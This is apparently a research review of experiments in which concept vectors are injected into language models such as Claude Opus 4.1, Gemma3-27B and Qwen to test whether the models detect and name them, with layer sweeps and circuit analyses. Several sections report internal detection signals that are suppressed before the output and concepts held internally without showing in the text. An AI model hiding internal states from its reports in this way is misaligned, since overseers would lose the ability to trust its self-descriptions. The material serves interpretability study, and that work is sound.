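|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true of the state | The grader compares the concept named with the one added |
| Grounding | A different state would lead to a different description | Replies differ between injection and control trials, and between concepts |
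| Internality | The state's influence does not pass through text the model has written | The claim to notice something must not come after the word |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers a fact about its state before or while describing it | The yes-or-no question, which gives only indirect evidence |

The last criterion is the hardest to test. The vector may make the model more likely to talk about bread, and answering "yes" may be the easiest way to get to the subject. Lindsey therefore tried a version of the question that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 could then bring up bread either way, but it still claimed to detect a concept on 18% of 50 trials. The vectors also didn't make it say "yes" more often to 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

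### The layer sweep

For each model, Lindsey tested roughly evenly spaced layers at strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, with 50 trials for each combination. In Opus 4.1, strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. At strength 2, the success rate peaked at one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of trials at its best setting. The production models gave no false positives.

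Twenty percent of 50 trials is about ten replies, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%. Choosing the best of many combinations also tends to select one that scored well partly by chance. The location of the peak is more certain than its height, since the same layer came out best in another experiment with a different prompt. The rate isn't comparable with Gemma3-27B's 38%, because that figure counts detection alone, while Opus 4.1 also had to name the concept.

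When the injected vector is weak, the model usually denies noticing anything. It also fails when the vector is too strong, because the concept dominates its reply, as when the vector for "vegetables" led it to say "fruits and vegetables are good for me". The model did not report some concepts even at strengths where it reported others.

The model's reports also depend on its being told what to look for. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injecting a concept at the best layer raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

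#### Injection below the band

*LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, a news article about the study, reports that the effect disappears completely when the concept is injected too early or too late. The failure of early injection is hard to explain by the number of remaining layers alone, because a vector added low in the stack has more layers above it than one added two-thirds of the way up.

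One possible reason is that a vector from a low layer captures the word poorly. According to Lad and colleagues, the lowest layers are still assembling words from their tokens, so a vector recorded there may contain more information about spelling than meaning. Another is that the layers between injection and detection incorporate the added vector into their normal processing, so nothing unusual remains to be detected.

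#### Injection above the band

When Lindsey added the concept at later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned it without recognising an injected thought, or recognised one only after writing the word, as in the "amphitheaters" reply. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* points out that naming the concept is unsurprising, because a "bread" direction added near the output makes "bread" a likely word. But detecting the injection needs further components, such as the MLP in layer 45 of Gemma3-27B.

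So a late injection still changes what the model writes, but the model can no longer report the injection before it affects the text. The argument from remaining layers predicts this, but so does a detector at a fixed depth, which would miss anything added above it. The sweep can't distinguish these explanations, because moving the injection to a later layer leaves fewer layers after it and also brings it closer to, or past, any such detector.

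#### Other models

In the other Claude models, the success rate typically peaked in the latter half of the layers, but not always as sharply. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best overall, and among the rest, more capable models were not clearly better. A model that rarely succeeds at any layer can't show much of a peak, so the flatter curves don't necessarily mean these models report concepts equally well from many depths.

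Post-training also made a large difference. None of the base models Lindsey tested named injected concepts more often than they gave false positives. Some variants trained to avoid refusals had high false positive rates, although those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 still made clearly more correct reports than false ones. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) later applied the same protocol to two large open models, using 821 concepts, and found no false positives.

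### Three more experiments and their layers

Lindsey ran three other experiments on how Claude handles concepts in its internal state, using the same 50 concept vectors. The experiments did not all indicate the same depth.

One experiment tested whether a model confuses an added concept with the text it is reading. Lindsey added the concept's vector only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to say what word it thinks about when reading the sentence or to repeat the sentence. A grader matched the word against a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. All the models did well above chance at both giving a related word and copying the sentence exactly. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was the same as in the main experiment.

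This test is less demanding because the model doesn't have to detect anything. But it shows that the model can use later tokens to retrieve a concept stored at earlier ones. The vector was absent from the tokens where the model wrote its answer, so attention must have carried the information there.

In the next experiment, Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, then wrote the start of the model's reply for it, which is called a prefill. The prefill was an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say it, and models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefill, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread.

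Adding the vector only during the follow-up question did not have a similar effect, so Opus 4.1 seems to check the word against something it stored before the word appeared, such as its prediction of what it would say. The model also uses an internal state more naturally here than in the main experiment, because the prompt doesn't mention injected thoughts.

The effect was largest slightly over halfway through the layers. The layer that worked best in the other two experiments, about two-thirds of the way through, was not effective here. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms support different kinds of introspection.

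In the remaining experiment, instead of injecting a concept, Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. He measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the sentence's tokens and the vector for that word. Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Even when told not to, most models represented it more strongly than a baseline of other unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction, whereas mentioning that someone often thinks about it had a weaker effect or none.

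The difference between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank toward the end. In Opus 4.1, the similarity fell back to the baseline by the last layer, so the word was readable inside the model without influencing what it wrote. In the Claude 3 models, the similarity stayed above the baseline through the last layer.

| Experiment | Where the vector went | Depth in Opus 4.1 |
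|---|---|---|
| Detecting and naming a concept | From before the question to the end of the reply | Best at about two-thirds |
| Naming a concept while copying a sentence | The sentence's tokens | Best at the same layer |
| Accepting a forced word as intended | The sentence's tokens, before the forced word | Best slightly over halfway |
| Thinking about a word on request | Nowhere (similarity measured instead) | Not given for Opus 4.1 alone, but typically the latter half across models |

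The last row, unlike the others, comes from decoding rather than injection. It shows the depths at which a model represents a concept it has brought to mind in response to an instruction, and these include the band where injected concepts are easiest to report. The models didn't have to describe this state, so the overlap doesn't show that they could have.

### What the peak measures

Lindsey acknowledges that the curve is ambiguous, because the sweep added each vector at the layer it came from. The peak two-thirds of the way through the model could mean that later layers are good at reporting what enters there, or that this layer supplies the clearest vectors.

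Detection depends on a vector's content as well as its length. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8 before Opus 4.1 detected any, and even then it claimed detection on only 9 of 100 trials, fewer than for concept vectors of the same length. However, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at strength 4, although they have no obvious meaning and the words the model named showed no pattern. A vector can apparently be detectable without representing a concept the model can name.

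Work on steering, which aims to change a model's output rather than have the model report anything, also links a vector's effect to the layer it comes from. In Gemma-2-2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that a vector's effect across layers closely followed how well the logit lens could read the answer, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 on five tasks. Some of the correlation arises because both increase with depth. Controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation for the five tasks from 0.78 to 0.51.

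This supports the idea that vector quality shapes such curves, but it doesn't explain Claude's curve. Logit-lens readability peaked at layers 23 to 25 of 26, whereas Opus 4.1's reports declined well before the last layer. The study also took each vector from the layer where it was used, so it has the same ambiguity.

The experiment with forced words gives some evidence for the other explanation. Its vectors were made the same way as those in the sentence-copying experiment and added at the same tokens, but its best layer was lower. If a single measure of vector quality determined the best layer, both experiments should have peaked at the same layer. The task the model performs with the concept must matter too, unless the two tasks rely on different parts of the vector. They might, because a vector recorded just before the model talks about bread could contain both the idea of bread and a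 plan to mention it.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested whether a steering vector works at layers other than the one it came from. They made vectors for behaviours such as flattery and refusal by comparing activations on opposite answers to multiple-choice questions. When they added each vector at the layer it came from, steering worked best at and around layer 13 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B Chat. When they added the layer 13 vector at each of the other layers, its effect was even stronger at some earlier layers but dropped steeply at around layer 17.

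The weaker results below layer 13 in the original sweep therefore probably came at least partly from poorer vectors, not from the model being unable to use a good one there. The drop at layer 17 looks more like a processing limit, since Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then. If Claude's reports behaved the same way, the lower edge of the band would mostly show where concepts become well represented, and the upper edge where it is too late to report them. But choosing between two answers is a different task from reporting an internal state, so the comparison only suggests what to look for.

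### A sweep that would separate the two

The direct test is to measure S(a, b) for every pair of layers. An experimenter would take the vector vₐ from layer a and add it at layer b:

h_b ← h_b + α · n_b · vₐ / ‖vₐ‖

Here n_b is the typical length of the residual stream at layer b, and α sets the strength. The rescaling is necessary because the residual stream usually grows with depth, so a vector from a high layer could overwhelm the stream at a low one. The experimenter would also have to try several values of α at each layer, because Panickssery and colleagues warn that using the same multiplier at every layer can distort which layer looks best. Lindsey's curve for Opus 4.1 uses strength 2 at every layer.

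If reports were most common when vectors from many layers were added two-thirds of the way through the model, the peak would reflect how the model processes the addition. If vectors taken from the layer two-thirds of the way through worked best wherever they were added, the peak would reflect how well that layer represents concepts. It could also reflect both.

The results would be hardest to interpret if injection succeeded only when a and b were close together. Layers may encode the same concept in different formats. If they do, a vector injected far from its source layer would fail for a reason unrelated to either explanation. To check this, the experimenter could use ordinary text to fit a linear map from layer a's activations to layer b's, and apply the map to the vector before injection. If vectors for the same concept failed without the map and succeeded with it, that would suggest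 that the formats differ.

A full grid would pair every layer a vector is taken from with every layer it is added to. With 12 layers, four strengths and 50 trials per setting, it would need 28,800 replies, compared with 2,400 when the two layers are always the same. A smaller experiment could add the vector from two-thirds of the way through the model at every layer, then add the vectors from every layer at the two-thirds point. This takes 23 pairs of layers instead of 144, which allows more trials for each. With 200 trials, the uncertainty around a 20% success rate would shrink to about 5 or 6 points either way. The experimenter could choose the strengths on half of the concepts and measure success on the other half, so that a setting that did well by chance would not be mistaken for a peak.

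## Why detecting and naming an injected concept peak at different layers

Lindsey's success rate for concept injection combines two rates, one for detecting the concept and one for naming it:

P(detects and names) = P(detects) × P(names, given that it detects)

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues measured detection and naming separately in Gemma3-27B. The model detected concepts most often when they were injected in the middle layers, and named them most often when they were injected near the output.

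### Separate curves for detection and naming

Macar and colleagues measured naming on its own by starting the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". The model only had to finish the sentence, so the result didn't depend on whether it would first claim to detect a thought. They call this forced identification.

When 500 concepts were injected at different layers, detection peaked for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification rose toward the last ones. The model most often both detected and identified a concept when it was injected at layer 37 of 62 (60% of the depth). The concepts it detected most often also tended to be those it named most often, but only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. If a single mechanism produced both answers, the two rates should correlate across concepts at every layer.

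A concept vector injected near the output is easy for the model to name because it directly raises the probability of the concept's own word. Detecting it is harder because the model has to turn the vector's presence into a different word, "yes", and few layers remain for that.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) also separated naming from detection in two models with Mamba layers, which pass a running state from token to token. When the models were given the start of the reply, Mamba-3's top prediction was the injected word for 49 of 101 words, and Nemotron's was for 93 of 99. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that either model would have noticed the injection unprompted.

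A score that requires a model to both detect and name the concept will tend to peak where both rates are fairly high. Opus 4.1's peak at two-thirds of its depth could be a compromise between the two tasks, and not the best layer for either. Vector quality alone can't explain why the Gemma curves differ, because detection fell and naming rose with the same vectors.

### How an injection becomes a "yes"

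In Gemma3-27B, detection depends most on the MLP in layer 45, 73% of the way through the model. When Macar and colleagues replaced that MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.0% to 24.2%. They also copied the outputs of single components from injected runs into runs without an injection. Only the layer 45 MLP's output clearly increased how often the model claimed to detect something.

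The team then split the MLPs into separate features using transcoders, which are trained approximations of an MLP. For an injection at layer 37, the features suggest this sequence:

1. The injected vector activates a very large number of features in the layers just above it, most of all in layer 38. These "evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger.
2. The evidence carriers suppress a much smaller group of "gate" features in layers 45 to 61.
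3. The gates normally promote the answer "No" and are most active when there is no injection. In ordinary text, many of them respond to words that come just before a "no".
4. Once the gates are suppressed, the default "No" loses its support and the model can answer "Yes".

The best evidence for this account comes from experiments on the gates. When the team reset 200 of them to their values from runs without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model could still name many concepts that it no longer reported detecting. Copying the suppressed gate values into runs without an injection raised detection to as much as 25.1%. Resetting the 200 features that most promote "Yes" made no real difference, so the model seems to say "Yes" mainly because something has stopped it from saying "No".

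The evidence carriers work collectively. Lowering detection from 38.6% to 13.8% required resetting 441,000 of them. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite", and others respond to general elements of text, such as interjections. Resetting them also reduced forced identification to 38.3%, a larger drop than resetting the gates caused. This fits the idea that they carry information about the concept itself.

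This circuit would explain why late injections are hard to detect, since they enter above the most important gates, which are at layer 45. Some gates are in higher layers, so detection should weaken gradually. Naming depends much less on the gates, so it can keep improving with later injections.

Detection rates also vary widely among concepts injected at the same layer. At layer 37, the model detected 55 of the 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 others. It detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. The evidence carriers still suppressed the main gate when the concept was "monuments", but less strongly. In one trial, "irony" influenced the reply without producing a report. The model denied detecting anything, then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

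A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors happen to point toward "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by finding the direction that best separated detected concepts from undetected ones. Giving well-detected concepts the values of poorly detected ones along this direction lowered their detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except this direction instead lowered the rate to 44.4%. Much of the signal therefore lies outside it.

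They also subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected both the difference and its negative. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two. For pairs of well-detected concepts, it detected both 23.3% of the time. The model also doesn't seem to claim detection just so it can discuss the concept, because it still detected injections, without false positives, when the prompt penalised mentioning any concept.

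### How training affects detection

The base version of Gemma3-27B shows no special role for layer 45, and its main gate responds much more weakly to injections. To find which training stage makes detection possible, the team tested published versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B and then trained more versions themselves. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, with injections at layer 25.

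| Training | Difference, in points |
|---|---|
| Published model trained to imitate example replies | −11.5 |
| Published model after preference training | +9.8 |
| Imitation-trained model, then preference training on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| The same, with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation-trained model, then imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
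| Base model, then preference training without the imitation stage | +8.4 |

The preference training here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. Imitating the preferred replies wasn't enough, so the contrast between good and bad replies seems to matter. The subject of the replies mattered less, since training on any single subject, such as maths or code, produced some detection.

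These effects are modest. When Macar and colleagues applied the same method to the base version of Gemma3-27B, the best result was a 4.6-point difference, compared with 38.2 points for Google's finished assistant. They did not determine how preference training builds the gates. Refusal training, however, makes reports less frequent, apparently because it teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states.

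The team also trained a single vector to improve reporting in Gemma3-27B and applied it in every trial, with or without an injection. Training used 400 concepts and rewarded the model for naming an injected concept and for saying "no" when there was none. On 100 other concepts, the vector worked best when added at layer 29. It raised detection by 74.7 points, forced identification by 21.9 points and the rate of doing both by 54.7 points, still without false positives.

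The trained vector improved detection when added at any layer in a broad range, but it improved forced identification only in a narrower band. With the vector at layer 29, the model also did better on concepts injected above that layer, and the curve across injection layers kept roughly the same shape. The vector therefore seems to make an existing mechanism more sensitive without moving it to another depth.

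The training did not improve the model's self-knowledge in general. Afterwards, the model recognised 16.1% of the replies it had not written as not its own, down from 36.3%. On one set of questions, when a hint had changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint 21.5% of the time, down from 37.5%. Its replies were much shorter in both tests, probably because the training examples were short, confident statements.

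### Whether something changed, and where

An injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes", so a "yes" to a yes-or-no question doesn't establish that the model detected it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) notes that asking the model to locate the change reduces this problem, since the model has to choose among several places. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such a task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They listed ten labelled words in the prompt, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked the model to answer with that word's label or "none".

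They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not pick up clues from its own reply and no other model had to grade it. Averaged over six sets of labels, the three models located 44% to 66% of the injections, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten positions. With no injection, Qwen3-4B correctly answered "none" on 89% of prompts and Gemma-3-12B on 88%, but Llama-3.1-8B on only 63%. The team screened each model's vocabulary and kept the 300 words with the best results, so the location scores apply to concepts that work well.

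Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. Heads are the units within an attention layer that gather information from other tokens in parallel. The team found two groups, which they call gate heads and router heads.

| Model | Layers | Best injection layer | Layers with gate heads | Layer with router heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3 | 17–23 (47–64%) | 24 (67%) |
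| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0 | 13–16 (41–50%) | 17 (53%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 0 | 21–28 (44–58%) | 29 (60%) |

The gate heads influence whether the model reports any change. The team selected 32 of them in each model. In runs with an injection, they replaced these heads' outputs at the last prompt token with outputs from a run without an injection. In Gemma, this raised the share of "none" answers from 23.8% to 80.7%. The reverse replacement, in runs without an injection, raised the share of answers that named a position from 12.2% to 62.6%. Qwen and Llama showed the same pattern.

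The router heads influence which position the model reports. Each model has only one or two, and they attend to the token just after the altered word. When Zou and colleagues forced them to attend to a different position, that position became the most common answer, given on 63% of trials in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma.

The most informative experiment combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3% to 5%. But when the gate-head outputs came from a run without an injection, the models usually answered "none", even though the router-head outputs still carried a position. Information about the location of a change can therefore be present in the upper layers without appearing in the answer.

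The best injection layers are surprisingly low compared with layer 37 in Gemma3-27B. The task probably explains much of this, because here the vector is present only at one earlier word and attention has to carry its effects to the last token. In Llama, the gate heads start reading at layer 13, so a much later injection would come too late for them. The model also never has to name the concept, so the vector doesn't need to represent its meaning well.

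The gate heads appear to come before the router heads partly because the team searched for gate heads only in layers below the router heads. But separate evidence from the activations at the last prompt token supports this order. Runs that would answer "none" began to separate from runs that would name a position, and the ten positions became clearly distinct from one another several layers later.

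### Noticing a change without knowing its content

These results concern location rather than content, so they leave open how much information a model has about what it has detected. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that it may have very little. They ran their version of Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126.

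In Qwen, detection peaked at 53.9% of coherent replies when the concept was injected at layer 30 (32% of the depth), while correct naming peaked at 13.9% with injection at layer 70 (74%). This resembles the split in Gemma3-27B, but Qwen's naming peak is less certain because many of its replies were incoherent around layer 70. In Llama, detection (31.7%) and correct naming (12.9%) both peaked at the same layer, layer 30 (24%).

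When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to choose common, concrete and pleasant words. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Lederman and Mahowald reason that if the models knew something about the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it.

The grading weakens this argument somewhat, because the grader counted closely related words as correct, which meant wrong guesses were bound to be mostly unrelated. Even so, correct naming never exceeded 14% at any layer, so partial knowledge can't have been common.

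Two further experiments changed naming more than detection. In one, the team put the injected word into the conversation beforehand by making the model reply "Bread." instead of "Ok." to the instructions. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. At layer 35 in Qwen, for example, naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Naming had an advantage because the answer was already in the text, but neither model claimed to detect anything when the word appeared without an injection.

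In the other test, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the user's message instead of continuing it through Qwen's reply. Detection hardly changed. But Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when it was injected at layers 50 to 90, while there was no clear difference at layers 20 to 40. Late injections therefore seem to produce the right word largely by pushing the model toward it as it writes. This is also the most likely reason forced identification rises toward the last layers of Gemma3-27B.

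The detection rates are also hard to interpret, because at many layers the models said "yes" almost as often when asked whether a different model had received an injection. They had just read that model's conversation but had no evidence about whether it had received one. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused later experiments on Qwen's layers 20 to 35, where the gap between the two rates of "yes" answers was large.

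At early layers, the model reported an injected concept more often when asked about itself than when asked about another model. The researchers first took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state, but later lost confidence in that interpretation. The question about another model came in a much longer prompt, and an equally long prompt about the model itself also produced few reports at the early layers. With a short prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

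### Which answer comes first

All three studies suggest that models determine whether something has changed before they identify what or where it is. The studies measured this order in different ways.

| Study | Whether something changed | What or where it was |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Depends most on the layer 45 MLP | Naming works best for injections near the output |
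| Zou and colleagues | Gate heads at 41–64% of the depth | Router heads at 53–67% |
| *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* | Often clear from the first token of the reply | Right name about 15 to 43 words into the reply |

Zou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about layers because both answers form at the same token, but their second answer is a position rather than a concept. Macar and colleagues tested concept naming, but they traced how the model produces "yes" in much more detail than how it produces the name.

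Lederman and Mahowald found an order across the words of the reply rather than across layers. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The model uses all its layers to produce each word, so a delay of 30 words doesn't show which layer produces the name. It suggests that the name was often not ready when the model output "yes", and that continued injection gradually made the right word more likely.

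Models probably detect and name an injected concept through partly parallel routes. The concept is in the residual stream from the start, and Gemma3-27B can often complete the supplied sentence with the right word even when the gates block detection. So although detection comes first, the model doesn't necessarily use it to identify the concept.

The studies' findings about the components involved seem to conflict. In Gemma3-27B, replacing one whole attention layer at a time hardly affected detection, and no single head seemed critical. Zou and colleagues, however, changed the answers by replacing 32 attention heads in several layers together, which could expose an effect that single replacements miss. Their task also relies more on attention, because the vector is present only at an earlier word. In the Gemma3-27B experiments, the injection continues while the model answers, so MLPs can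 respond to it directly. The two kinds of gate have similar roles, but nobody has shown that they are part of the same mechanism.

### What the detector responds to

When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length, the models reported a position no more often than when there was no injection. Gemma located none of 180,000 random injections. On this basis, Zou and colleagues argue against a general mechanism that responds to any disturbance, which Lederman and Mahowald's finding might suggest.

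This comparison favours the concept vectors, because the team chose the concepts that worked best but did not select the random vectors. It still shows that the size of a disturbance isn't enough. Successful concepts also differed from unsuccessful ones mainly in how strongly the gate heads responded to the change. In Qwen, successful concepts changed the "key" vectors, which these heads compare with their queries, 1.22 times as much as unsuccessful ones did, but the heads' queries responded to the change 1.80 times as strongly.

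A detector can respond only to certain directions without its output showing which one triggered it. In Gemma3-27B's circuit, for example, different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which then suppress many of the same gates. The resulting "yes" contains no information about the concept, even though earlier layers do. That would reconcile Zou and colleagues' selective detector with Qwen's guesses of "apple".

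Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They accept that models detect injections accurately, but ask whether a model represents a fact about its own state or merely responds to something irregular and reports it. Zou and colleagues answer that detecting an irregularity can be part of introspection, as long as the report depends on an internal change and doesn't directly translate that change into words. In their gate experiments, the models often answered "none" while the router heads carried a position, which supports the second condition.

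They also tested whether odd text would have the same effect as an injection by replacing one of the ten words with the concept word or a random word, without injecting anything. The models named the replaced word's position on only about 1% to 11% of trials. But a replaced word hardly stands out in a list of arbitrary words. A stronger test would use a word that clearly clashes with an ordinary sentence and check whether the same gate heads respond to it.

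## A detection signal that weakens in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B

If a model's upper layers keep its answer at "No" by default, as they do in Gemma3-27B, the model could carry a sign of an injection and still deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. When asked plainly, the model almost always denies an injection, but the logit lens shows a strong "yes" in the layers just below the top.

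### An injection that ends before the question

The experiment has two turns. In the first, the team tells the model in a user message that the researcher can inject thoughts, and supplies a fixed reply, a pair of empty brackets. While the model processes these tokens, the team adds a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 (33–66% of the depth). They then remove the vector and, in the second turn, ask the model whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message. They start its answer with "The answer is" and record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

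The text is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't detect the injection from anything odd it has written. The vector also isn't added at the tokens where the answer forms, so it can't directly push the answer toward "yes" or the concept's name, as it could in Lindsey's trials. Any difference between the answers must come through attention, from the keys and values stored for the first turn.

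The concept may still just remain in those stored states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* objects that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this and claim only that the model's answers carry information about the injection, not that the model monitors its own states.

Measuring the model's probabilities reveals effects that would be hard to see in sampled replies. With the plain prompt, an injection raises the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, but nearly every sampled reply would still be "no".

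### The layer curves

The logit lens shows no "yes" until about layer 48 (75% of the depth). The gap between trials with and without an injection is widest around layers 58 to 62 (91–97%), where the probability of "yes" after an injection approaches 100%. The detection signal then drops sharply in the last two or three layers.

The signal may begin before layer 48 (75% depth), since the logit lens works poorly on earlier layers. The most important MLP for detection in Gemma3-27B is at a similar depth, 73%, but that figure comes from disabling components rather than from a lens.

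*Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (Vogel, 2025), an earlier report by the same lead author, shows more of the curve. When Vogel injected "cat", "Yes" rose in two separate stages. The first rise, at layers 46 to 52, appeared only with a strong injection and a long prompt explaining introspection. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, appeared under every condition and, to a lesser extent, without any injection. The first rise is therefore the more specific sign of an injection. "Yes" fell in the last two layers in every case.

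The choice of injection layers also affects detection. Vogel searched all possible ranges and settled on layers 18 to 33. With the long prompt, this range raised the final probability of "yes" from 53% to 89% for "cat", and from 20% to 73% for "bread", which was not used in the search. But when the vector stayed on during an ordinary reply, the model no longer talked about cats or bread. Apparently, an injection can be easier to detect while having less influence on what the model talks about.

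### Which of nine concepts

The team also tested whether the model's internal states show which concept they had injected. The model saw a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, and had to answer with a number. The team shuffled the list between trials, read the probabilities of the digits at each layer, and calculated how much the answers depended on the injected concept:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

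H is uncertainty in bits. A perfect score would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The calculation leaves out the "no injection" option.

The score rises and falls much as the signal for "yes" does, peaking at layers 61 to 62 and dropping in the last layers. At layer 62, it was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with a document explaining how the model might access its earlier states. A score of 1.05 bits is equivalent to narrowing nine candidates to between four and five.

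That average combines very different results for different concepts. With the explanatory document, the model gave "programming" 99.7% of the probability when it was the injected concept, but also 43% when averaged across all nine injected concepts. "Truth" averaged another 32%, so these two answers received three-quarters of the probability. With the best prompt, which reached 1.66 bits, the model recognised "programming", "death" and "truth" at least 86% of the time but never recognised "cats" or "bread".

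A remaining bias toward the word "music" would not by itself lead the model to the right digit in a shuffled list. But a trace of music in the stored states could make that option stand out, without the model detecting that anyone had put it there.

### What the prompt changes

The explanatory document also has a large effect on detection. It describes how later tokens can read stored states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. Adding it raises the average probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. The false positive rate rises only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the document does more than encourage the model to agree. Meaningless Latin filler of the same length, a cheerful text about gardening and a history of human introspection all helped less.

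The rates are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the nine concepts partly for how well the model detected them. The post *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, explains this choice and covers an earlier version of the study.

The explanation doesn't have to match what was done to the model. In some trials, the prompt falsely said that the researcher had retrained the model's weights. Accuracy in those trials was 84%, compared with 70% for the true description with the same document. Accuracy here is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so guessing gives 50%.

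When the prompt was vague, asking only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68% even without a document. It was 72% to 84% with one, and the Latin filler gave the best result. This question may be easier because the injected concept really is more prominent, so the model can say so without noticing an intervention. Vague wording doesn't help every model. In Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found fewer detections and more false positives when the prompt described injections as strong associations "on the tip of your tongue".

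Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiments on two larger models, training the concept vectors from three random seeds instead of ten. The accuracy figures below are for the prompt that correctly describes the injection. The last two columns give the best concept score under any prompt.

| Model | Layers | Accuracy, no document | Accuracy, explanatory document | Best concept score | Layer |
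|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64 | 50.1% | 69.6% | 1.66 bits | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 75.2% | 37.9% | 0.92 bits | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | 55% | 88.6% | 1.19 bits | 78 |

The document lowered Llama's accuracy because it made the model answer "yes" 97% of the time without an injection. The accuracy figure implies that an injection then lowered the rate of "yes" answers to about 73%. Qwen2.5-72B improved with any document, even an irrelevant one. Its weak result without a document agrees with *Can LLMs Introspect?*, in which the same model almost never reported an intervention.

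The signal weakened in the final layers of all three models. In each, the concept score peaked about two layers from the top, at 97–98% of the depth.

The relationship between detection and identification varied by model. Across the 24 prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's probability of "yes" after an injection correlated with its concept score (r = 0.68), but neither larger model showed a significant correlation. Even in the smaller model, the concept score was highest under a poetic prompt where detection accuracy was at chance. The correlation doesn't account for false positives, so a prompt that makes the model say "yes" whether or not a concept was injected can still count as sensitive.

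### Control questions and uncertain answers

The team also asked the model unrelated questions after the same injections, as Lindsey did with Claude. The shifts below are the largest under any document, using the accurate description of the injection.

| Question | Example | Largest shift toward "yes", in points |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious "yes" or "no" | Can humans breathe underwater without equipment? | Under 0.2 |
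| No settled answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| Confusing | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| Detecting an injection | Do you detect an injected thought? | 39.1 |

The confusing questions are a problem for the detection claim because, under several prompts, their answers shifted toward "yes" more than the answer to the detection question did. The correct answer to each is "no", but common misconceptions make the model unsure. There are only four of these questions, so one or two could account for much of the average, but they still show that injecting a concept can produce a sizeable shift toward "yes" that has nothing to do with detecting the concept.

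Uncertainty alone doesn't explain the main result. With the explanatory document and no injection, the model assigns "yes" a probability of only 0.8%, so it starts out confident in "no". Its answers to pizza-type questions start near 50% and shift much less. Random vectors of the same length shifted the detection answer by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for concept vectors.

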